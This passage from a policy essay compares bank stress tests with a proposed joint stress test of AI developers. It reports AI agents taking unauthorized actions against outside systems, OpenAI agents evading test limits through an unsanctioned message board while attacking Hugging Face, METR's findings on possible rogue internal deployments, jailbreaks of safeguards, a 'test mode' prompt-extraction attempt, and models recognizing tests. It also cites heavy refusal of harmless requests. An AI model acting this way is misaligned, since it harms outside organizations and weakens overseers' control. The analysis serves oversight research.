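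Irregular's mistake does not explain every case that year. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests under deliberately permissive conditions. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions involving real outside systems. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a separate security test of OpenAI's models. Different organizers ran these tests, but they all gave a capable model an attacking task while it had some route to the outside world. Developers and governments therefore shared a risky practice even when they used different suppliers.

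The Hugging Face case also involved correlation inside one company. Tieman and Markou note that hundreds of agents took part and that few refused. Copies of one model are likely to make the same decision in the same situation, so a developer gains little safety from having them monitor each other.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents by late September. OpenAI then said that its models may have breached or otherwise harmed more than 100 outside organizations (McKay, 2026, *OpenAI Has Sent Notices of Sketchy AI Behavior to Over 100 Organizations*). With so many cases, a data office could look for common causes statistically if the companies recorded the supplier, test environment and model version for each incident.

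Irregular had told Google about the problem by late July, but the public did not learn that Google's model was involved until September. Requiring testers as well as developers to report incidents would therefore make sense. There are few testers, and they work across the industry. The research organization METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon to assess frontier risks. A mistake in METR's methods could affect all five, but METR is also unusually well placed to notice a problem they share.

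Outages are harder to interpret. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble within about three hours on September 3, 2026, according to the blog post *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), and none of the companies gave a clear cause. They may have depended on the same cloud or network company. Or users of the first service to fail may have rushed to the others and overloaded them, which would be contagion. The timing could also have been a coincidence. Minute-by-minute traffic figures would probably show which explanation is right, but nobody outside the companies has them.

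### One shared cause among five developers

In the earlier calculation, five independent developers, each with a 2 percent yearly risk of a serious failure, had a 9.6 percent chance of at least one failure in a year. Now suppose that a fifth of each developer's risk comes from a single shared cause, such as a flaw in a tool that all five use. Each year, there is a 0.4 percent chance that this cause occurs, and when it does, all five fail.

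Each developer's total risk is still 2 percent, so its chance of failing for reasons of its own, in a year when the shared cause does not strike, must be 0.016 / 0.996, or about 1.61 percent. A year without any failure requires that the shared cause does not strike and that all five avoid failures of their own:

0.996 × (1 − 0.0161)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.919

The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 8.1 percent, which is lower than before. The chance that all five fail has risen from about 3 in a billion (0.02 to the fifth power) to 0.4 percent, which is more than a million times higher.

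| Part of each developer's risk that is shared | At least one fails | At least two fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.38% | 3 in a billion |
| One fifth | 8.1% | 0.65% | 0.4% |
| One half | 5.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| All | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

All four rows average one failure every ten years. A shared cause only makes the failures more likely to happen at the same time. A supervisor who looked at each developer separately would see a 2 percent risk in every row and could not tell the rows apart.

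Where a single failure could be catastrophic, as with a pathogen, the chance of at least one failure remains the relevant measure, and correlation slightly lowers it.

The chance that all five fail matters when people count on having an alternative. A hospital that loses one model can switch to another, and a developer whose monitoring system has broken down can borrow a rival's, as long as the rival's still works. That chance also matters for repairs, because the few people who can investigate a serious failure cannot be at five companies at once.

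These two aims can conflict. Suppose a regulator makes the developers use five different tools, each as risky as the one they shared. The chance that all five fail drops back to almost nothing, but the chance of at least one failure returns to 9.6 percent. If the worry is pathogens, this change makes things worse. Repairing the shared tool is better on both counts, since it lowers the chance of at least one failure to about 7.8 percent and makes a failure of all five extremely unlikely. Diversity is more useful against undiscovered flaws, which developers cannot yet repair.

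The one-fifth share is an assumption, because nobody has measured the true figure for serious failures. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between any two developers' failures, somewhat below the 0.26 to 0.39 that Gorbett and colleagues and Kohli found for errors on test questions. Even at 0.2, if developer A has a serious failure, the chance that developer B has one in the same year rises from 2 percent to about 21 percent. A council that hears of a failure at one developer should therefore alert the other four immediately, without waiting to learn the cause.

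## How coordinated stress tests work in finance

Once supervisors know what several firms have in common, they can estimate how badly a single shock would hurt them all. Bank supervisors do this with stress tests, in which they estimate how each bank would fare in a specified severe scenario. The Federal Reserve tests large American banks every year and normally uses the results to set part of each bank's capital requirement.

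### From an invented recession to a capital requirement

The Fed's economists first invent a recession, which they apply to every bank. They describe it with 28 variables, such as unemployment and interest rates, according to the staff memo *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025). In the scenario for the latest test, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent, while house prices fall by 30 percent, commercial property prices by 39 percent and share prices by 58 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026).

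The recession in a stress test scenario has to be severe even when the economy is doing well. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Fed, explained why in the speech *Stress Testing Banks* (Bernanke, 2013). If the scenario were only somewhat worse than current conditions, the test would be easiest to pass in a boom, just when banks should be preparing for trouble.

The staff then run the scenario and each bank's data through 21 models, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). Some models project losses on loans, others losses on trading, and others revenue and expenses. The projections cover nine quarters. Banks with large trading businesses also face a hypothetical market shock in the first quarter, and the most interconnected banks must assume that their largest trading partner defaults.

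The Fed makes these projections itself so that a bank cannot improve its own result with optimistic forecasts. This takes a lot of data. For the 2013 test, supervisors collected details of more than 350 million consumer loans.

The models also assume that a bank's balance sheet stays the same, so a bank cannot restore its capital ratio by selling assets. The Fed wants banks to have enough capital to keep lending in a recession without having to shrink.

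Subtracting the losses from revenue gives the path of the bank's capital. The main measure is common equity tier 1, which is mostly shareholders' money, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The Fed publishes each bank's results in June. Since 2020 it has used them to calculate a stress capital buffer:

buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends (as a percentage of risk-weighted assets)

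Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $60 billion of capital, a capital ratio of 12 percent. The table shows its stress test in billions of dollars. The figures are invented and ignore taxes.

| Period | Revenue after expenses | Loan losses | Trading losses | Capital at the end | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 60 | 12.0% |
| Quarter 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 50 | 10.0% |
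| Quarters 2 to 4 | 9 | 17 | 0 | 42 | 8.4% |
| Quarters 5 to 9 | 17 | 9 | 0 | 50 | 10.0% |

The ratio is lowest at the end of the fourth quarter, 3.6 points below where it started. If the bank plans to pay $2 billion in dividends over the next four quarters, that adds 0.4 points, so its buffer is 4 percent.

The buffer is added to the 4.5 percent minimum for every bank, so this bank needs 8.5 percent. If it entered the recession with exactly that much, losses would reduce its capital to 4.9 percent and dividends would reduce it further to 4.5 percent, so it would still meet the minimum at its lowest point. The very largest banks must also hold a surcharge. A bank that falls below its total requirement faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

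The buffer cannot be lower than 2.5 percent, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. In the 2026 test, 32 banks lost a combined $708 billion, and their overall capital ratio fell from 12.8 to 11.2 percent before recovering to 12.7 percent. For a bank with the same 1.6-point decline, the test would raise the buffer above the floor only if planned dividends exceeded 0.9 percent of risk-weighted assets.

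The decline was smaller than in recent years, even though loans had grown by about 10 percent in 2025 and loan losses were higher. This is partly because the Fed's models project more income in a recession for banks that have recently earned more. A good year therefore makes a recession look less harmful to banks, which is a problem if, as Crockett observed, indicators of risk look best near the peak of a boom.

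### The 2009 test

The Fed and other American regulators first tested the largest banks together in early 2009. Unemployment had risen from 5 to 9 percent in a year, banks were still writing down assets, and investors did not know how much more the banks would lose. The regulators chose the 19 largest bank holding companies, each with more than $100 billion in assets, according to Third Way's *Banking Crash Tests*.

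The regulators projected losses of about $600 billion over two years in the harsher of two scenarios, and told ten of the banks to raise a total of $75 billion in equity. The second figure is much smaller because banks keep earning money in a recession and already have some capital. Hirtle recalls in *The past and future of supervisory stress testing design* that public discussion before the results was mostly about losses. The regulators also projected net income and calculated its effect on each bank's capital ratio, which was one of the hardest parts of the exercise.

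Bernanke called the test one of the critical turning points of the crisis because it gave investors credible information about losses. Eighteen of these firms were still in the program in 2013, and their overall ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets had risen from 5.6 to 11.3 percent by the end of 2012.

Bernanke had helped run the test, and the government was doing many other things to calm the panic. The Treasury had also promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. This made it much safer to publish bad results, since investors knew that a bank with a shortfall would get the capital either way.

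Share prices give a more independent view of what investors learned. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would need capital, but not how much. Banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls lost value when the results came out. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2017) found unusually large price movements and heavy trading around later results, so publication seems to have remained informative after the panic ended.

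The regulators had little time in 2009, so they had to start from the banks' own loss estimates, which they then questioned and adjusted. They took several more years to build models that did not depend on the banks.

### Why banks can still be tested one at a time

Bernanke argued that a common scenario adds a macroprudential dimension to supervision because it lets the Fed see how one shock would affect the largest banks collectively. It does show their total losses. If 20 banks would each lose $10 billion on commercial property, the Fed learns that together they would lose $200 billion, which no single bank could have told it.

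But the Fed calculates each bank's result separately and then adds up the results. In the fire sale described earlier, the banks' own sales pushed prices down and caused further losses. The Fed's test would count only the initial loss, because its models hold balance sheets constant and no bank ever sells assets.

The Fed's scenario already includes large price falls, many of them based on what happened in 2008, when there were plenty of forced sales, so the test includes some of the second-round effect. However, the price falls do not depend on what banks own today. If every bank doubled its holdings of some bond, a forced sale of that bond would be much worse, but the test would not make its price fall further in response.

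The stress test includes one direct link between institutions, because it assumes that a bank's largest trading partner defaults. If bank A's largest partner is bank B, A's result includes the loss from B's default, even though B's own result may show B surviving comfortably. Nobody calculates how A's losses would affect A's other partners.

Kress and Zhang describe the stress test as a partial equilibrium analysis, which leaves out how firms affect each other. This omission is part of their case that the rules are mostly microprudential. Fed governor Michael Barr likewise argued in a dissent, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), that the test ignores the contagion that would occur if several large banks got into trouble at once. He therefore wants the Fed to compensate with cautious assumptions elsewhere. Those assumptions help, but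 they cannot show which banks would spread contagion.

### Asking firms how they would react

The Bank of England tried to fill this gap with its system-wide exploratory scenario, which ran from June 2023 to November 2024. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades.

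The Bank had in mind the events of September 2022, when the price of British government bonds fell sharply. Funds that used borrowing to manage pension money had to raise cash quickly, so they sold more of the same bonds, and the Bank stepped in to buy them. Banks had plenty of capital throughout, so a conventional stress test would have missed the problem.

The scenario was a sudden market shock lasting ten business days. In the first round, each firm reported how much cash it would need and how it would get it, such as by borrowing from a bank, selling bonds or withdrawing money from a fund. The Bank compared the answers, told firms how conditions would differ from what they had expected, and asked them in a second round how they would respond.

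In an invented example, ten funds each plan to borrow £1 billion from banks, but the banks plan to lend only £6 billion in total. When the Bank tells the funds this, they say they would sell £4 billion of corporate bonds instead. Dealers, who normally buy bonds from one customer to resell to another, are willing to take only £1 billion. The remaining £3 billion of bonds has no buyer near the expected price, even though every firm's plan is sensible on its own.

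In the exercise, many funds had counted on extra loans secured by government bonds, but banks were less willing to lend than the funds had assumed. Firms also planned to sell more sterling corporate bonds than others would buy, so trading in that market was likely to seize up. The government bond market held up better, partly because the pension-related funds had built larger cushions after 2022.

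This is much closer to macroprudential supervision than the American test. The Bank could see second-round effects because it asked buyers and sellers about the same ten days, and it did not need a model of how each firm would behave. But it relied on what firms said they would do, and people may act differently in a real panic. Two rounds may also be too few, since the firms' new plans can conflict with each other too. The exercise was also slow, taking almost a year and a half to cover the ten days.

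Firms could be candid because the exercise was not pass-or-fail. The Bank published findings about the system and did not use the exercise to set any firm's capital requirement. If admitting they would stop lending could have cost banks money, some would probably have promised to keep lending.

### Testing recovery instead of capital

Capital does little to protect banks against some shocks. If an attacker scrambles a bank's customer records, the bank might be unable to pay anyone for three days, even with twice the capital it needs. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) therefore also run cyber stress tests, which measure how well banks can restore their services.

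In a 2024 stress test, the ECB told 109 banks to assume that all their defenses had failed and that a cyberattack had badly damaged the databases of their core systems. The banks had to explain in writing how they would keep essential services going, inform customers and authorities, and restore normal operations. Twenty-eight of them also had to carry out an actual recovery test, and supervisors visited those banks to check the evidence.

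The ECB found that banks generally had response plans but needed to improve them. It used the findings in its regular supervisory reviews of each bank. It did not use a formula to raise capital requirements for banks that recovered slowly, and extra capital would not have restored the databases any sooner.

The Bank of England's 2022 test was voluntary and concerned retail payments. Its scenario involved corrupted data, which is harder to handle than an outage. After an outage, a bank mostly wants to restart as soon as possible, but restarting quickly with corrupted data could send thousands of false payments to other banks, which would then have to work out which ones to reverse. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee normally expects a bank to complete payments by the end of the day they are due, but it concluded from the test that missing this deadline may sometimes do less harm than meeting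 it.

A step that protects one bank can also hurt others. A bank that disconnects from the payment system stops its bad data from spreading, but its customers' payments for salaries and house purchases no longer reach other banks. If several banks disconnect at once because they all use the same damaged software, few banks may be left to receive payments. Testing each bank's recovery separately would not show this, so supervisors need to compare the banks' recovery plans.

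### Model monoculture

A common test can also create correlated exposures. For years the Fed published only general descriptions of its models, and bankers complained that the models were a "black box". Bernanke acknowledged the complaint in 2013 but worried that if the Fed published everything, banks would have less reason to maintain their own models and might simply adopt the Fed's, which would make the test easier to pass. Because all models have blind spots, one mistake could affect every bank in such a "model monoculture".

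Suppose a published model projects losses of 4 percent on a certain type of loan in a severe recession, when the true figure would be 10 percent. These loans look attractive to banks because the test requires too little capital for them. A bank that moves $10 billion into them would lose $600 million more in such a recession than the test projects. If 20 banks do the same, the system would face an extra $12 billion in losses, all in the same recession. A secret model could contain the same error, but banks would find it harder to exploit.

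Barr expects banks to shift toward assets that the models treat favorably. They could also put on temporary hedges that reduce their losses in the test but would be unrealistic to maintain in a crisis, and they might spend less on their own risk management. Governor Lisa Cook has raised a similar concern that publishing scenarios in advance may lead banks to adjust their balance sheets, and she has urged the Fed to also run exploratory scenarios, according to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

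Aiken and colleagues concede in their memo that disclosure could contribute to a monoculture, and that risks might build up in areas the test treats gently while the Fed waits for comments on a change. But they think disclosure has important benefits. Banks can plan better when they know how a new line of business will affect their requirement. Investors can judge a bank's risks more accurately, and academics and analysts can find mistakes in the models. Fairness also matters, since the Fed's calculations can require a bank to hold billions of dollars more in capital.

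Most of the people with the time and money to study 21 models work for banks, which weakens the argument about finding mistakes. They will object when a model overstates losses, for example by projecting 10 percent when the true figure is 4, but they have a strong incentive to keep quiet when it understates them. Barr calls this a one-way ratchet. Independent researchers could correct some of the imbalance, but they lack the banks' data.

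Keeping the models secret does not remove the danger of monoculture either. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the Fed's tests were already suppressing diversity in banks' risk management and exposing the whole system to the weaknesses of the Fed's models. It would replace the models with a simple, conservative capital ratio. Such a ratio is hard to get wrong, but it treats safe and risky loans alike, which gives every bank the same reason to choose the risky ones.

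Much of the difficulty comes from using one test both to discover risks and to set a requirement. Banks can reasonably ask for a requirement to be predictable, but a test is better at finding unknown weaknesses if banks can't predict it. Barr would separate the two purposes by making the tests nonbinding and raising minimum capital requirements instead. Banks would then gain much less from gaming the test, and the Fed would have less reason to publish its models.

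### The Federal Reserve's changes in 2025 and 2026

The Fed announced in December 2024 that it would make its stress test more transparent and the results less volatile. Bank trade groups sued that month to get more say in the process. In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. Governor Adriana Kugler voted for the proposal but warned that it would base capital requirements partly on outdated information about banks' balance sheets, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*.

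On October 24, 2025, the governors voted 6 to 1 to propose publishing the models and scenarios for comment every year, as ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025) reports. The Fed released its full model documentation, including the equations and coefficients, with the proposal. Barr objected that the release could not be undone if the comments showed that disclosure was a mistake.

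The governors also disagreed about changes to the models. Barr calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, equal to roughly $115 billion of capital. The staff expected changes to the revenue model to offset most of this and leave requirements about the same overall. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the new revenue model would use estimates that the banks supply.

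In February 2026 the Fed decided to keep existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models that reflected public comments, so the 2026 test had no effect on requirements. Barr dissented again, and his *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026) described the buffers as frozen "at outdated levels". All the banks stayed above the minimum in the June results and then returned record amounts to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks.

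The Federal Reserve's governors adopted the final stress test rules on September 29, 2026, by six votes to one, with Barr against (Federal Reserve, 2026). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) reports that the Fed will take comments every year on its scenarios and on any important change to its models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks instead of one, and the worse result will count. From 2028, the Fed will average the results of two consecutive tests, so a bank whose capital ratio falls by 3.6 points in one test and 2.0 in the next would have its buffer based on a decline of 2.8 points. The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half.

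One part of the 2025 proposal would make the scenarios harder for banks to exploit. In the 2026 test, banks saw a draft scenario in October and the Fed tested their balance sheets as of December 31, so they had more than two months to adjust. The proposal would move the balance-sheet date to September 30, about two weeks before the draft comes out. Banks could still arrange their balance sheets to suit the models, which change little from year to year.

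Neither final rule, as 鲍 describes them, would require the test to estimate how one bank's distress affects another. The second market shock may reveal a weakness that the first did not, but the Fed will still apply it to each bank separately.

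## What a stress test across AI developers would look like

Nobody has yet given the leading AI developers the same hypothetical emergency and compared what they would do. The closest exercise is an assessment of four companies by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. They also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

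METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

METR assessed companies instead of single models. Outside testers usually see a model around the time of its release, so they can miss models that a company uses only internally. A company can be assessed on a regular schedule, whatever it has released. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this approach much more promising for judging the risk that models act against their developers' intentions.

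METR acknowledges the pilot's limits. Any company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its confidential information. Companies could also redact or anonymize that information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It depends on good relations with them, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. But the companies could not veto the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

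These limits weaken a study of the whole industry more than a review of one company. If the company with the weakest safeguards drops out, the remaining results make the industry look safer than it is. Anyone looking for correlated exposures also has to compare companies, even if they never publish a ranking.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) sets a goal of regularly assessing whether the frontier AI industry "in aggregate" poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of AI, by combining assessments of each company. This would help measure aggregate risk, but it would not show how the companies would affect each other in an emergency, because METR did not present them with a common shock or compare their plans for dealing with one.

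### The second round

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists another exercise, from August to October 2026, which matches the dates of METR's work at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

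Part of this result is hard to interpret without data from other companies. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, it found that progress was 1.4 times as fast. The figures may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Running the same tests on every company's internal models would help explain the difference.

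METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had made no redactions to a lighter METR review of a different risk, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic probably redacted more from the R&D assessment because competitors would learn more from details of how it trains its models.

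Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company on December 4, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, replied that commercial secrecy may justify not publishing the material, but does not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. Bank supervisors similarly collect data on millions of loans and publish only the results. Supervisors running a stress test of AI developers would also need to see confidential material without publishing it, and would need an office secure enough to hold it.

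### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, after relaxing some external safeguards. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models kept to their original instructions well when a user tried to override them. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70 percent of questions, which avoided many errors but made them less useful.

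Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models it tested, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse.

Neither company attempted an exact comparison, and one of OpenAI's tests shows why that would be difficult. Its human testers had developed conversations that got particular models to disobey their instructions, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to other models. The Claude models did better than o3. OpenAI had expected this because its testers had aimed the attacks at its own models.

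A common test could correct for this by collecting attacks from every developer. If five developers each contributed 200 attacks that work on their own models, analysts could try all 1,000 on every model and see how often an attack found at one company also works at another. Large common tests are practical, since Anthropic describes a project that generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model must choose between conflicting principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, which suggests the models are less alike in such choices than in their errors on multiple-choice questions.

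The 2025 exchange involved two companies that trusted each other enough to take part. Getting more companies to share evidence privately seems hard. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people have tried to arrange this and that it is very difficult in practice. Each company might find it easier to deal with a central organizer than with all of its competitors.

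### How a common test would work

A test for AI developers should borrow mostly from the Bank of England's system-wide exercise, in which firms learned how other firms' plans would affect their own. The staff of an AI council could organize the test. Besides the developers, they should invite the main cloud companies, testing firms and about a dozen large customers, because the developers' plans will depend on them.

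The organizers would choose a scenario using the data office's records of shared suppliers and methods. They would present it as the news might arrive, for example as a warning at 9 a.m. on a Monday about a widely used piece of software. They would also have to say what still works, or each company would assume whatever suits it. Companies could know the general type of scenario in advance, but not the details.

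Everyone would then answer the same questions on a common template.

| What the company reports | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Time to find all affected systems | 9 hours |
| Services it would stop, and for how long | All internal agents, for 3 days |
| Work that would continue without monitoring | 4,000 agent-hours |
| Help it expects from others | 20 investigators from security firm S |
| Help it could offer others | Computing for 2 percent more users |
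| Basis for each answer | A drill, a past incident or a guess |

The rows on help matter most because the organizers can add up the help listed and check whether it exists. The last row would discourage companies from presenting guesses as facts.

Companies would have about a week to submit their first answers. They should also carry out part of the plan, as 28 banks did in the ECB's cyber test. A developer could shut down an internal model or rebuild one system from a clean copy while an examiner times it.

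In the second round, the organizers would tell each company which of its assumptions were false and ask for a new plan. They would repeat this until the plans were compatible or clearly could not be. The exercise should take about six weeks, because at the Bank of England's pace, developers would have replaced most of the models involved before it ended.

The organizers should publish the weaknesses that the companies share and the size of any shortage, but keep attack methods secret until the companies have fixed the weaknesses. They should also name the companies that took part, refused or left. Participation in AI testing is often voluntary, and some companies refuse. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing in September 2026. Results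 for individual companies should go only to the company and its regulator, at least at first, because companies will admit more if their competitors cannot use the results against them.

Each problem would then need a deadline and someone responsible for fixing it. A regulator should not punish a company for admitting a weakness, but it should punish false answers, refusal to take part and missed deadlines. Thomas's proposed scale of sanctions would work here. A minor violation would lead to extra testing or stricter monitoring, and a major one to a large fine or the suspension of a model.

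Antitrust law is also an obstacle, because competitors may violate it by planning together how to serve each other's customers. Thomas wants Congress to exempt coordination on safety, and suggests that the president could start sooner with a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. Companies would also reduce the legal risk by sending their plans only to the organizers.

### An attack through a shared supplier

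Suppose five developers use the same free software to run their models, and an attacker has hidden malicious code in an update. The code has been there for twelve days when a warning arrives.

Each developer plans to hire 20 investigators from security firm S to find out what the attacker reached. The firm has 30, so each plan looks realistic on its own, but together the developers need 100.

Other conflicts would appear only when the organizers read the plans side by side. If developer A uses developer B's model to look for intruders, and B plans to disconnect all outside customers until it knows its systems are clean, A will lose its search tool on the first day, and this contagion from B will add to the common shock.

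Several developers might also have to turn off their monitoring because it runs on the infected software, leaving their agents to work unmonitored. A single company might accept that risk for a day. But if the organizers add up the answers and find that most of the industry's internal agents would be unmonitored at the same time, they have a good reason to ask the companies to stop the agents too.

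After such a test, the developers could agree on who gets investigators first, keep an older version of the software ready, and pay for more people to check updates. These steps are inexpensive compared with training a model.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came fairly close to this scenario. OpenAI's agents got around their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that other developers download. If the agents had altered popular files there, one developer's failure could have spread to many others through a shared supplier.

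### A flaw in several companies' safeguards

In one scenario, the organizers would give every developer a confidential description of a jailbreak. Each developer would report whether the technique works on its models, how serious the result is, how long a fix would take, and how it would affect ordinary users.

The answers are comparable only if "serious" means the same thing everywhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) outlines a scale that the company is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

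- how much it adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone can find or obtain it

Suppose the technique works on four of the five developers' models, and the repairs would take 2, 3, 5 and 10 days. The fastest developer plans to announce its repair on day 2 and describe the technique, so that users know what happened. This is responsible for a company acting alone, but it would leave the other three affected developers exposed to a publicly known attack for another 1, 3 and 8 days, or 12 days in total.

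Now suppose the fastest developer shares its repair with the others before announcing it, and they can adapt it within two days. All four could be safe by day 4, and an announcement then would expose nobody. Waiting is worse if criminals already know the technique, because users would go without a warning for two more days. The companies should settle in advance how they would choose and who would decide.

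The repairs can also interact. Anthropic fixed a bypass in its Fable 5 model by training a better classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The new classifier stopped the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users can switch to another model if one company does this, but if four companies do it in the same week, people who repair vulnerable software may have their requests blocked by every good model. The organizers would need answers from some of those people as well as from the developers.

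### The largest provider stops

Suppose three providers serve all the demand for advanced AI, and each has spare capacity equal to 15 percent of its current load. The numbers are invented.

| Provider | Current demand | Spare capacity | Spare capacity at the other two | Demand left unserved if this provider stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 42.5 |
| B | 30 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
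| C | 20 | 3 | 12 | 8 |

If A stops, B and C can take over only 7.5 of its 50 units. Yet each customer's backup plan may have been sensible on its own. A customer who uses one unit would have found that B and C had room for one more. But if A has fifty such customers, all fifty plans rely on the same 7.5 units.

The second round could be worse. If A's customers switch to B and C in proportion to those providers' size, B receives 30 extra units and C receives 20. Each provider then faces twice its normal demand with only 15 percent more capacity. Unless they turn customers away quickly, their own services may fail too.

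Requiring more spare capacity would be expensive. If a provider with share *s* of the market stops, the others need spare capacity equal to at least *s* / (1 − *s*) of their current load to replace it. That is 25 percent for C, about 43 percent for B, and 100 percent for A, which means B and C would have to keep as many computers idle as they use.

There are cheaper options. Suppose 5 of A's 50 units are essential, such as hospital work. B and C can take all 5 if they know which customers to admit first. If they admit A's customers at random, only about 15 percent of the essential work will get through. B and C could also move some requests to smaller models. If a smaller model needs half the computing, they could serve all 100 units by moving 85 of them to it. Many customers would probably accept that for a few days.

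The organizers also have to specify what has stopped. If A's data centers lose power, the 42.5 units are unavailable until power returns. If A has only withdrawn its best model, its computers can still run another model.

Something like the milder case happened in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code demonstrating an attack. On June 12, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that the order also covered the company's own foreign employees.

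Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer, was querying Fable 5 about once a minute with a script and lost access at 9:59 p.m., about four and a half hours after the order arrived. Users got an error message with instructions to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier.

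This was a fairly gentle test of the industry's ability to replace a model. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so few companies can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and its computers were still running. A similar order six months later covering every model the company offered would have been much closer to the loss of provider A.

The reason for the order is more worrying, because all eight older models that Anthropic tested, from three companies, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was recommending as a replacement. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, but the government's testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong. If officials had applied the same standard to every model, they might have had to withdraw the substitutes as well. In the invented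 market, losing A and B together would leave C with 3 spare units for 80 units of demand.

A regulator should therefore take part in the exercise too. It needs to find out beforehand whether an order against one model would, if applied consistently, remove most of the alternatives. With a common test, officials could have learned within a day or two that other models behaved the same way.

### Models that recognize a test

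In the supplier and withdrawal scenarios, people make most of the decisions and know they are in an exercise, so firms may promise more than they would do in a real emergency. When the organizers test a model's own behavior, the model may also respond differently because its input looks like a test.

OpenAI gives an example from the 2025 exchange. A tester told Claude Sonnet 4 that it was now in "test mode" and asked it to reveal its instructions in another form. In its reasoning, the model treated the instructions it had received as possible role-play or manipulation. It resisted the attack, but its suspicion, though reasonable, also kept it from giving the reply that its original instructions required.

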